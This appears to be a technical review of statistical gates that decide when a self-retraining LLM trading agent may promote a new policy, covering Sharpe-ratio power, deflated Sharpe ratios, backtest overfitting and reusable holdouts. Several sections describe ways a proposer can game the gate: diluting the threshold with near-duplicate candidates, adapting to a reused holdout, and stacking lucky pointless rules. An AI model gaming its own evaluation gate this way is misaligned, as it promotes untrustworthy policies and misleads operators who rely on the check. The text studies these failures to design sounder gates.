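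These figures apply only to testing whether a policy makes money. Comparing a policy with an incumbent requires the Sharpe ratio of d, the difference between their returns, which is the mean of d divided by its standard deviation, annualised. The more closely the two policies' returns are correlated, the more market noise cancels out in d. Suppose the candidate has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.62, the incumbent has 0.40, and their returns are equally volatile.

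| Correlation between the two policies' returns | Sharpe ratio of the difference | Years needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 1.56 | 2.6 |

A small edit, such as moving a loss limit from 5% to 8%, can leave the returns of the old and new policies highly correlated, which makes a given gain easier to detect. But small edits also tend to produce small gains. At a correlation of 0.99, detecting a Sharpe ratio increase of 0.05 would take about 50 years of data.

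The gate should also scale both policies to the same volatility before subtracting their returns. Otherwise a candidate that doubles every position of a profitable incumbent would look like an improvement.

### Losses that have not happened yet

*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) points out that a ratio based only on the mean and standard deviation of returns overstates the skill behind investments with negative skewness (large losses are more common than large gains) and fat tails (extreme results are more common than in a normal distribution). Selling insurance against market crashes produces returns like this, with a small income most days and an occasional very large loss.

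Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, developed a correction that requires a longer record from such a policy. With a measured monthly Sharpe ratio SR, the number of months needed to reject a true ratio of zero at the 5% level is

1 + (1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²) × (1.645 ÷ SR)²

where kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme results are, is 3 for a normal distribution. A measured annual ratio of 1 is a monthly ratio of 0.29. With normal returns, the record has to cover about 35 months. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it has to cover 58. (Even 58 months is shorter than the 6.2 years above, because this formula starts from a measured ratio of 1 and doesn't require an 80% chance of success.)

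The correction only works if the sample contains some of the large losses. Suppose a policy gains 0.05% on a normal day but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing 60%. Its expected return is

0.999 × 0.05% − 0.001 × 60% ≈ −0.01% a day

so on average it loses money. But the chance that it gets through 500 trading days, about two years, without a loss is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case a $100,000 account grows to about $128,400 with no drawdown at all. The measured standard deviation is zero and the sample shows no skewness, so the correction has nothing to correct. The lower bound with the 1.65 is 0.05% a day, and the gate promotes the policy. If the loss then comes on the next day, the account falls to about $51,400.

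A longer test raises confidence only slowly. The policy's expected return is zero if the daily chance of the loss is about 1 in 1,200. To be 95% confident that the true chance is lower, the operator would need about 3,600 trading days without the loss, or 14 years. The bound from Thomas and colleagues that makes no assumption about the distribution is stricter. It would reject the policy after 500 good days and keep rejecting it for about 41 years, but only if the operator entered 60% as the largest possible loss. The operator would need a source other than the test data for that figure.

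Trading smaller amounts doesn't make this a good policy either. Cutting every position to a sixth limits the loss to 10%, but it cuts the daily gain by the same factor, so the expected return is still negative. The operator has to find the danger some other way, for example by reading what the policy does or simulating a crash.

### What published tests look like

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) is the most systematic check on how researchers test trading agents. It audits 91 papers on trading with LLMs, 75 of which contain a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and five predictions before examining any of the papers.

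About half of these tests (51%) deducted no trading costs, and another 40% applied a flat rate. Only 9% modelled costs from data, such as the gap between buying and selling prices. Costs can determine whether an agent that trades often makes or loses money. At 0.1% per trade, an agent that buys and sells its whole portfolio once a week pays about 10% of the account a year.

Among tests with a stated length, the median was 12 months, and a quarter covered six months or less. By the calculation above, a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 26% chance of passing a 12-month test and a 17% chance of passing a six-month one. Of the 54 papers that reported how many assets they tested on, 20 used ten or fewer.

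The 75 papers were weakest at controlling for leakage. In 24, the test period was known to come after the main model's training cutoff. In the other 51, the model's training data may have included text about the test period, and 50 of those papers did nothing to control for it. Only six papers used live or forward testing as their control, and only one used a chronologically consistent model.

Zhang expected longer tests, and tests that included costs, to report lower Sharpe ratios, but only 13 papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test this. The audit covers one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Language models coded the papers, although a script checked every quotation they relied on, and a second round on 18 papers agreed with the first in at least 89% of cases on each field it compared. Zhang sells research tools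 in this area, but he has published the data so others can check it. The audit shows that most of the published tests could not have detected a failing strategy, but it does not show that the strategies fail.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EVOQUANT*, describe a system with a much more explicit gate than most. An LLM diagnoses the weaknesses of an existing strategy and proposes edits, and code decides whether to accept them. The code first rejects candidates that don't run, trade too rarely, exceed a drawdown limit or differ too much from the original. It then gives each remaining candidate a score:

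score = gain in Sharpe ratio on validation data + gains in Sharpe ratio and return on out-of-sample data − penalties

Validation data is data that the operator holds back for choosing between candidates. Each term in a candidate's score has its own weight, including the penalties for a larger drawdown, for results that differ between the two periods, and for results that worsen under higher costs, slower orders or slightly different settings. A candidate replaces the incumbent if its score exceeds a threshold. The system stores promising candidates that lack evidence and rejects the rest.

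Mao and colleagues ran the system for 20 rounds at a time on seven strategies for Chinese shares and Bitcoin, using daily prices from 2020 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio on the test data rose for all seven. The average rose from −0.66 to 0.30 according to their results table, but from −0.298 to 0.538 according to the abstract. One Bitcoin strategy still lost money, with a ratio of −1.05 after the changes.

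But the test data was probably not unseen. The score rewards gains on out-of-sample data, apparently the same data on which Mao and colleagues report their results. The template for the LLM's diagnosis prompt also includes the test Sharpe ratio. The system could therefore choose edits because they performed well in the test period.

Their experiments on one strategy for Chinese shares fit this explanation. The full system raised its Sharpe ratio by 0.98. The ratio rose by 0.65 when random edits replaced the LLM's targeted ones, but by only 0.13 without the promotion step. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among edits rather than writing good ones. It is unclear whether this reflects real skill, because the gain for this strategy shrank from 0.98 to 0.05 when Mao and colleagues moved the dates that separate training, validation and test data. The other three strategies for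 Chinese shares kept gains of between 0.25 and 0.65.

A cleaner version would decide every promotion using the validation data, and would keep the test data hidden from the LLM and out of the score until the end. Even then, the evidence would come from backtests, and Mao and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready to trade real money.

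## Correcting for the number of policies tried

Most of EVOQUANT's improvement came from choosing among edits. But if an agent tests 100 worthless policies on the same data, a few will score well by luck, and the agent will put those forward. Premise 3, that a pass is still informative after many attempts, therefore needs a gate whose threshold rises with the number of policies tried.

Suppose all 100 policies have a true Sharpe ratio of zero and the test covers four years. Each measured ratio then has a standard error of 0.5, and a gate designed for a single policy would require a ratio of 0.82 at the 5% level. If the policies' returns are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one has a measured ratio above 1.

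### The best score that luck produces

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by comparing the winner with the best score that luck alone would produce on average. This expected-maximum threshold is

threshold = √V × K(N)

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

N is the number of trials (policies tested) and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, so √V is the standard deviation. K(N) is how many standard deviations the best of N Sharpe ratios typically lies above the average. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

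For 100 trials, the first Φ⁻¹ term is 2.33 standard deviations, the level that one score in 100 exceeds. The second is 2.68, the level that one in 272 exceeds. The best score is sometimes far above the first level, so the formula takes a weighted average of the two, which is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, luck alone produces a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.27.

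| Worthless policies tried | K(N) | Average best Sharpe ratio over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 250 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 |

An agent that proposes one change every trading night reaches the third row within a year. After that the threshold rises slowly.

The formula assumes that worthless policies have an average Sharpe ratio of zero. This assumption fails if the candidates mostly buy shares and the market rises, because random picks then have a positive ratio too. A gate can avoid the problem by scoring the difference between the candidate's returns and the incumbent's, as in the previous section. The thresholds in the table then apply to the Sharpe ratio of that difference.

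### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Merely beating the threshold is weak evidence. The best of 100 worthless policies will beat its own average about 43% of the time. The deflated Sharpe ratio therefore measures how far above the threshold the winner is. If SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period and n is the number of periods,

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − threshold) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²))

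where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability and the threshold is also per period. The denominator is the previous section's correction for rare large losses. A common requirement is 0.95. With normal returns, the winner in the four-year example would need a ratio of 1.27 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 2.09, compared with 0.82 if it had been the only candidate.

A value of 0.86 means that a policy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would score lower than the winner 86% of the time. It does not mean that the winner has an 86% chance of being good, which would also depend on how many good policies there were to find. Harvey (2013) instead reduces the reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests.

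### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another check asks whether winning in one part of the data predicts anything about the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, argue that an ordinary holdout tends to be unreliable for investment backtests, and propose splitting the data in many ways instead. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the returns of all the candidates in a table, with one row per day and one column per candidate.
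2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, often 16.
3. Pick eight blocks as the in-sample half and use the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the candidate with the best score in the in-sample half.
5. Rank all the candidates on the out-of-sample half and see where that winner comes.
6. Count the share of splits in which the winner lands in the bottom half. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

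If the candidates are all worthless and independent, the in-sample winner is equally likely to rank in either half, so the probability is about 0.5 on average. If one candidate is clearly better than the others, the probability is close to zero. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, teaches the strict rule of rejecting anything above 0.05.

The measure only compares candidates with each other. If 99 candidates lose a lot of money and one loses a little, that one can win in every split, and the probability of overfitting will be zero.

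### An LLM's search with every trial counted

Both corrections need a complete record of the policies tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) presents a system that keeps one. An LLM assembles strategies from a fixed menu of market signals and trading rules. Every strategy goes through the same evaluation code, which adds the result to a trial ledger, so the LLM cannot run an unrecorded backtest. The evidence comes from backtests with estimated trading costs, not from trading real money.

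In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for 453 large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. By then the ledger held 102 trials, which put the threshold at 1.21. Over five years the standard error is about 0.45, so the best strategy was 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. This gave it a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the held-out years 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% in total, while holding all the stocks returned 40.8%.

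The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01 and gave no sign of this, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner kept its rank among them. In a separate search over 39 exchange-traded funds, the probability was 0.80, and the winner's ratio did fall from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data. The two measures detect different faults, which is a reason to compute both at the gate.

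Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better on the stocks. Its best strategy scored 0.44 in the search and lost 29% on the held-out years.

Gençay also repeated a shorter GPT-4.1 search five times. The five winning strategies returned 26% to 33% on the held-out years, but none had a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.29. All five also trailed an S&P 500 fund, which returned 51.5% over the same period. The runs do not count as five separate confirmations, because GPT-4.1 settled on the same family of strategies each time.

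Some policies do pass the tests. Over the nine-year held-out period for the 39 funds, the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio was above zero for an S&P 500 fund and for an equal holding of all 39. A trend-following rule returned 55% over the same period, compared with 23% for a random portfolio, but its interval included zero.

The correction depends on how many policies the search tried, so the same policy can get different scores. Holding all 453 stocks had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.99 as a single strategy chosen in advance, but 0.45 when Gençay judged it against the 102 trials of GPT-4.1's search, even though the returns were identical. An operator who writes down one idea before looking at the data therefore faces a much lower threshold than an agent that reaches the same idea on its hundredth attempt.

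Correcting for the number of policies tried does not protect against leakage, however. Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

### Putting the threshold inside the search

That system applied the correction after its search ended. A self-retraining agent never stops searching, so its gate has to apply the correction during the search. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) tested this. After each trial, code recalculates the threshold from the ledger. The code accepts a candidate only if it beats both the best so far and the current threshold, and checks the final choice again at the end. If nothing passes, the system reports "no certifiable discovery".

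He fixed the protocol in advance and ran 53 searches, each with a budget of about 100 candidates, using the same two LLMs on stocks and funds. Of the 37 searches with the gate, 36 ended with no certifiable discovery, while all 16 searches without it returned a strategy. In both groups, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy included zero on later data. The median Sharpe ratio of the ungated GPT-4.1 strategies for US stocks was −0.22.

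The gate stopped the system from recommending strategies it had no good evidence for, which is most of what a gate has to do when an existing strategy is already trading. It did not lead to better strategies, and the one it certified had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

These intervals typically extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large gains. Some of the rejected strategies may have been moderately good. Gençay did not include a strategy known to be good, so the study cannot show how often the gate would reject one.

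He also tried a rule that ends the search once the threshold has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Those searches stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full GPT-4.1 search, and their results on later data were similar to the full search's. If good policies exist but are rare, the rule could stop the search before it finds one.

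### How near-duplicates lower the threshold

If the threshold is calculated from the search's own record, an agent can lower it by testing more candidates with average scores. Suppose the ledger holds 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is 1.27, and the best candidate fails with a score of 1.10. The agent then tests 100 slight variations on an average candidate, and each scores exactly the average. K(N) rises from 2.53 to 2.77, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.354. The threshold is now 0.354 × 2.77, or about 0.98, so the original candidate passes with the same score of 1.10.

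Gençay calls this variance dilution. He shows that one average trial added to N others changes the threshold by a proportion of roughly

−(1 ÷ 2N) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln N)

which is negative for any N above 2. The fall in the standard deviation outweighs the rise in K(N), because K(N) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N).

An agent can do all of this without intending to, because LLMs tend to propose variations on what they have already tried. In most of the full GPT-4.1 searches, over 60% of the candidates had returns whose correlation with those of an earlier candidate was at least 0.95. The share was 69% when the LLM could see a threshold that was able to fall and 65% when it could not see the threshold. With three runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

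Gençay tested two defences. A variance floor sets a minimum for V, whatever the ledger contains. A high-water mark keeps the threshold from falling below its highest level so far. He replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average variations into each. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 with no defence, by 0.05 with the variance floor, and not at all with the high-water mark.

A floor helps only if it is high enough. He set his at 0.12, the tenth percentile of the variances in his earlier searches, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.35. Over his five-year search period, luck alone gives worthless policies a standard deviation of about 0.45. A floor of 0.12 would not have helped in the example above, because the diluted standard deviation was still slightly higher than 0.35. The test length gives a more natural floor. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study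 of trading on fast model decisions, calculates V from the test length and the policy's own ratio instead of the spread of the trials, so adding near-duplicates cannot lower it. With 545 trials and only 139 test days, the threshold was a daily ratio of 0.26, equivalent to an annual ratio above 4, and none of the strategies came close to it.

With a high-water mark, one bad candidate early on can block good ones for the rest of the search. Suppose the first ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.79. If the eleventh candidate scores 3 below the average, the threshold rises to 1.66 and stays there. This risk also gives an agent a reason to avoid unusual ideas.

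### How many different policies were tried

Near-duplicates also make N, the number of policies tried, hard to interpret. Testing the same policy 100 times provides only one opportunity for a lucky result. The effective number of trials is an estimate of how many independent trials would provide the same opportunity for luck. One simple estimate is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation), which gives about 9 for 100 candidates with an average correlation of 0.1.

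By this estimate, Gençay's full searches contained 10 to 32 effective trials. A stricter measure, based on the number of separate patterns in the returns, gave 6 to 8 independent return streams per 100 candidates. Using the effective number of trials would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

Some researchers do apply this correction. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups 2,304 trials into nine clusters of similar strategies and counts them as nine trials, which gives a threshold of 0.11 a month. With the same spread of scores, counting all 2,304 would have raised the threshold to about 0.25. The chosen strategy scored 0.09, below both thresholds.

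Using the effective number may be reasonable for a one-off study, but it is risky in a gate that an agent faces repeatedly. Near-duplicate policies raise the average correlation, which lowers the effective number, and they also reduce the spread of scores. Both changes lower the threshold. Gençay therefore uses the full count in the gate and calculates the effective number only afterwards. This makes the gate stricter than the formula implies, which may partly explain why so few searches passed.

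A research system can deal with the problem earlier by refusing to test near-duplicates. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes one in which an LLM proposes trading rules and code rejects any that only change one number in an earlier idea. The system also allows at most two candidates from each family of rules. With a limit of 50 trials, it can then test 50 reasonably different ideas, although somebody has to decide in advance what counts as different.

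### A more favourable result

One study of LLM search is more encouraging. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had several LLMs repeatedly rewrite the code of a Bitcoin trading strategy, keeping the versions that earned the most in a simulation of 2024. They then tested the winners on data from January to October 2025, which had not been used to select them. The original strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.82 on the 2025 data, while the winners of four searches, each covering roughly 750 to 1,050 programs, had ratios between 4.45 and 5.65.

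To rule out luck, Kvasiuk and colleagues compared profits with what random variations on the original strategy would have earned. The original made $47,000 in the 2025 test, with an estimated standard deviation of $15,100. The best strategy by Sharpe ratio made $724,000, about 45 standard deviations more, but it also traded 15 times as much. Under their model of trading costs, the original strategy would have made about $380,000 if its trades were scaled up to that volume. This comparison is weak evidence of skill, because scaling up the trades would by itself have raised profit by 22 standard deviations.

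The other evidence is better. The winning strategies earned 1.2 to 2.9 times as much in the 2025 test as scaled-up versions of the original, and the Sharpe ratio, which larger trades alone don't raise, improved in all four searches. But the test lasted only 283 days, so a single Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. The largest gain, 1.83, could be luck if the old and new strategies' returns were uncorrelated, but would be convincing if their correlation was 0.9.

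The simulation is a larger source of doubt. It fills an order completely whenever the price moves past the order's limit, and it uses prices combined from several exchanges. Kvasiuk and colleagues suspect that the combined data contain artificial patterns that no single exchange has, and they say the results do not carry over directly to live trading. Any such patterns would also be in the 2025 data, so a strategy that exploited them would pass the test. The original strategy's ratio of 3.82 is high for a forecast based on three moving averages, which also suggests that the simulation overstates performance.

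One of their experiments shows how selection can cause a gate to promote the wrong version. With the trading rules unchanged, a version found by searching for better forecasting signals earned 2.5 times as much as the original on the 2024 data, but 41% less on the 2025 data. After they retuned the trading rules for both versions using 2024 data, the new version earned 55% more than the original. The new signals had some value, but a gate based only on 2024 profit would have promoted them with the original trading rules, which did worse in 2025.

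### A holdout that can be opened once

Zhang's system adds a different protection, a final holdout that each campaign can use only once. The code writes a permanent record before opening the holdout, so the holdout counts as used even if the run crashes. Before the holdout stage, a candidate must pass every check on one set of data, and at most three candidates go on to a second set.

One LLM-written rule sold options on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays, earning a small income unless the fund fell. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the first set, 3.34 on the second and 0.26 on the holdout, and the system rejected the rule. It still made money on the holdout and passed eight of the nine checks, but its average profit per trade had fallen by about 90%.

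The rejection is less certain than it appears from those numbers. The holdout covered half a year and 72 trades, so the ratio's standard error is about 1.4. A policy with a true ratio of 2 would score this low about one time in nine.

In roughly two dozen campaigns covering options, funds, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, two results met the standards Zhang had set in advance. One links a high share of off-exchange trading in a stock to lower returns later. The other is that the biggest losers on the day of a market-wide crash tend to recover afterward. He presents both as research findings, not as strategies ready to trade. Some campaigns used short samples, and he acknowledges that their failures partly reflect a lack of data.

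His campaigns also exposed an error that correcting for the number of trials would not fix. Four of 232 simple rules for funds passed the first stage, including buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise. Both worked because the funds had gone up over the whole period.

### What a strict threshold costs

Raising the threshold to account for luck also makes it harder for a good policy to pass. In the four-year example, a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 64% chance of passing as the only candidate. As one of 100 candidates, it has to score 2.09, and its chance of passing falls to about 1.5%.

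The test can compensate by being longer. For an 80% chance of passing with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, the number of years needed is about

T = ((K(N) + 1.645 + 0.842) ÷ true Sharpe ratio)²

taking K as zero for a single candidate.

| Policies tried | Years needed, true ratio 1 | Years needed, true ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 8.2 |

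A self-retraining agent's candidate policy has to beat the incumbent, not just a Sharpe ratio of zero. The small edit in the previous section, which raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.62, took 2.6 years to detect as the only candidate and would take about ten years as one of 100. Most edits will improve a policy by less than this, so a gate that fully corrects for the number of trials will reject nearly all real improvements along with the false ones.

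Whether it is acceptable to wrongly reject some good candidates depends on the incumbent policy. If the incumbent is sound, wrongly rejecting a candidate costs only the extra return it would have earned, while wrongly promoting one puts capital behind a policy nobody has good reason to trust. If the incumbent is already failing, rejecting every candidate is no longer the cautious choice.

An agent needs less unseen data if it searches for policies on old data and tests only a few candidates on the unseen data. Zhang's system divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates on the shortlist. With three candidates, each has a 1.7% chance of passing by luck, and a policy with a true ratio of 1 needs about 8.8 years of unseen data instead of 25. The correction doesn't have to include the hundreds of earlier trials, because none of them used that data. But this works only while the data stay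 unseen, and an agent that revises itself every night will have reason to use them again the next day.

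## Limiting false promotions over many updates

When a gate reuses its test data, each result can shape the next candidate. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways in which a self-improving system ends up with false promotions:

- Choosing the best of a batch. If the gate tests eight candidates tonight and promotes the top scorer, part of the winning score is luck.
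- Testing many times. Even if the agent submits only one candidate a night, each test gives luck another chance.
- Adapting to the holdout. If the agent learns how earlier candidates did on a holdout, it builds later candidates partly from the test data.

A higher threshold, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio's, can correct for the errors that batches and repeated tests cause even when every test uses new data, but it doesn't correct for adapting to the holdout. Suppose an agent tests 100 worthless policies on the same four years of data, learns only whether each had a Sharpe ratio above zero, and then splits its money equally between the 50 or so that did. By luck, these have an average ratio of about 0.4. If their returns are independent, combining 50 multiplies the ratio by √50, to about 2.8. The deflated Sharpe ratio required about 2.1 after 100 trials, so the combination passes, although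 its true ratio is zero.

Sun and colleagues trace the remedy to two ideas from 2015. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which controls how much each answer reveals about the test data. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard for machine-learning contests that releases a new score only when an entry is a significant improvement. Researchers who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than in the theoretical worst case, but an agent that searches for whatever passes its gate may come closer to it.

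### How REUSE works

REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues designed, keeps one holdout for the whole run. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes up to K candidates, using its own development data and the list of past decisions.
2. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on every item in the holdout, and counts the items on which only one of them succeeds.
3. It calculates how likely the candidate would be to win at least that many of these items if each were a coin toss.
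4. If this probability is below the comparison's share of the error budget, the candidate passes. If several pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest gain.
5. The gate tells the proposer which candidate it promoted, if any. It returns no scores.

The error budget is the total chance of a false promotion that the operator accepts over the whole run, such as 5%. REUSE can divide this budget in advance because the proposer learns little from each decision. With eight candidates, a decision has only nine possible outcomes, since the gate promotes either one of the eight or none. Once the proposer's development data and random choices are fixed, each sequence of outcomes leads to one set of next candidates. Before opening the holdout, one could therefore in principle list every possible comparison. The gate sets its thresholds so that a lucky result anywhere on that list is unlikely.

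The list is long. Before round t, p promotions can have happened in C(t − 1, p) × K^p ways, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. In round 3, after one promotion, there are 2 × 8 = 16 possible histories. In round 50, after five promotions, there are about 62 billion. Each comparison gets the budget

δ = α × w × v ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

where α is the total error budget, w = 1 ÷ (t(t + 1)) and v = 1 ÷ ((p + 1)(p + 2)). The extra factor of K covers the choice within the current batch. The values of w over all rounds add up to 1, as do the values of v over all promotion counts, so the budgets of all possible comparisons add up to no more than α.

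Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement, whatever method the proposer uses. The theorem assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from a fixed population and have played no part in development, and that the proposer learns about them only through the gate's decisions.

Sun and colleagues show that even a proposer shown only a gate's decisions, not its scores, can defeat it if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions. A trading agent could attach a pointless rule, such as "hold no bank shares on Tuesdays", to each small but real improvement. The gate tends to promote the versions whose pointless rule happens to improve the score on the holdout. After enough promotions, the agent can combine these lucky rules into a candidate that scores well but has no merit. The proof covers only a class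 of gates closely related to REUSE.

### What the experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task, not on trading. A program predicted whether a patch of forest had a particular type of cover, and a small LLM proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. They ran this 30 times with a holdout of 2,000 items and 30 times with 10,000. They used a separate set of 50,000 items, which no method could access, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement.

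With the smaller holdout, the results over 30 runs were:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions | False promotions | Average final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, building on one of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Any gain, building on the incumbent | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally over 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
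| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of promotions that were false fell from as much as 20.7% to zero. But dividing the 5% equally also prevented every false promotion, even though that rule ignores adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories prevented them. Much of REUSE's larger gain probably came from screening. It sent a candidate to the holdout only after the candidate had clearly improved on development data. In a follow-up, this resulted in about four tests per run. A variant that used the holdout in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, none of them false.

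False promotions also did little lasting damage in this task. The rule that promoted any gain over the incumbent made 75 of them and still finished slightly ahead of REUSE. A classifier can recover from a bad change by making a better one later, but a trading agent doesn't get back the money a bad policy lost in the meantime.

### An illustration with ten years of trading days

Suppose the holdout contained 2,500 trading days, about ten years, and the gate counted each day as a win for whichever policy earned more. The two policies then disagree every day. With eight candidates per round and a 5% error budget, and with half of each δ spent on the promotion decision (REUSE uses the rest to estimate the size of the gain), the smallest reliably detectable gap between the shares of days won and lost is about

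√(2 × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2,500)

In round 1, δ is 0.05 × ½ × ½ ÷ 8, or about 0.0016, and the gap is 7.6 percentage points. The candidate has to win about 53.8% of days.

| Round | Promotions so far | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Share of days won | Equivalent Sharpe ratio of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.6 | 53.8% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 10.7 | 55.3% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 18.4 | 59.2% | 3.7 |
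| 250 | 5 | 20.7 | 60.4% | 4.2 |

The last column converts the gap into the annual Sharpe ratio of the difference between the two policies' returns, assuming that the difference follows a normal distribution. The edit that raised a policy's Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.62 had a ratio of 1.56 on this measure. The gate could just about detect it in round 1, but not by round 50. (The formula is a large-sample approximation. In round 1, the exact test is somewhat more lenient.)

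Promotions raise the required gap more than rejections do. In this example, the required gap rises by 3.1 points over 49 rounds without a promotion, and by another 7.7 if the agent has made five promotions by round 50. If the agent submits only its best candidate on development data each round, the required gap in round 50 after five promotions falls from 18.4 to 15.4 points.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to markets

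Counting winning days, like counting winning trades, ignores the size of losses. A candidate that wins 60% of days has a gap of 20 points and would pass in round 50, even if larger losses on the other days left it behind the incumbent overall.

A gate that promotes whichever policy wins on more days can also cycle through the same policies. Suppose three kinds of day are equally common. Policy A earns 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.2% on them, B earns 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.1%, and C earns 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. A beats B on two of the three kinds of day, C beats A on two, and B beats C on two. The gate could therefore replace B with A, A with C, and C with B, returning to the policy it started with. Each promotion would pass the gate's test, but none would raise the average return, which is 0.2% a day for all three policies.

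REUSE's version for continuous scores could use returns instead of wins, but it requires a limit on the largest possible gain or loss and needs more evidence to pass a candidate. If no policy could gain or lose more than 5% in a day, and the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.4%, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by about 0.085% a day, or about 21 percentage points a year, to pass in round 1.

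Market days are not independent either, since a calm or turbulent spell can last for weeks. Scoring whole months instead of days would reduce this problem and barely change the required Sharpe ratio. The holdout would shrink to 120 items and the required gap in round 1 would rise to about 35 points, but a real daily advantage would also add up over each month.

Changing market conditions are harder to deal with. The theorem covers performance on the population the holdout was drawn from, and no fixed population contains both the past ten years and the next year. The holdout also has to stay hidden from the LLM, and restricting it to days after the model's training cutoff would leave far fewer than 2,500 days.

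### Gates that use new data for every test

A gate can avoid the reuse problem by testing each candidate on data that did not exist, or that nobody had opened, when the agent wrote the candidate. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful, and the statistical version accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. The kth test gets an error budget such as α ÷ (k(k + 1)). Since these budgets add up to α, the chance of ever promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most α. Tests that a candidate fails also use up their budgets, and an operator who restarts the count at k = 1 loses the guarantee.

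Wu and colleagues compared this stricter gate with a separate 5% test for each candidate, in simulations of 40 rounds with artificial data. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs with the gate contained a false promotion, against 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. But the gate led to lower final performance in all four settings and used more data. Nearly all the false promotions it avoided involved changes that made no difference, rather than harmful ones. In a short run with an image classifier, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points. It rejected a second change that had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on 25,000 test draws.

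If there is a ceiling on how strong the evidence from any one test can be, the expected number of promotions is provably finite, however long the agent runs. As the budget per test shrinks, the agent eventually stops updating unless its tests can deliver stronger evidence. The guarantee also does not limit rare, very large losses.

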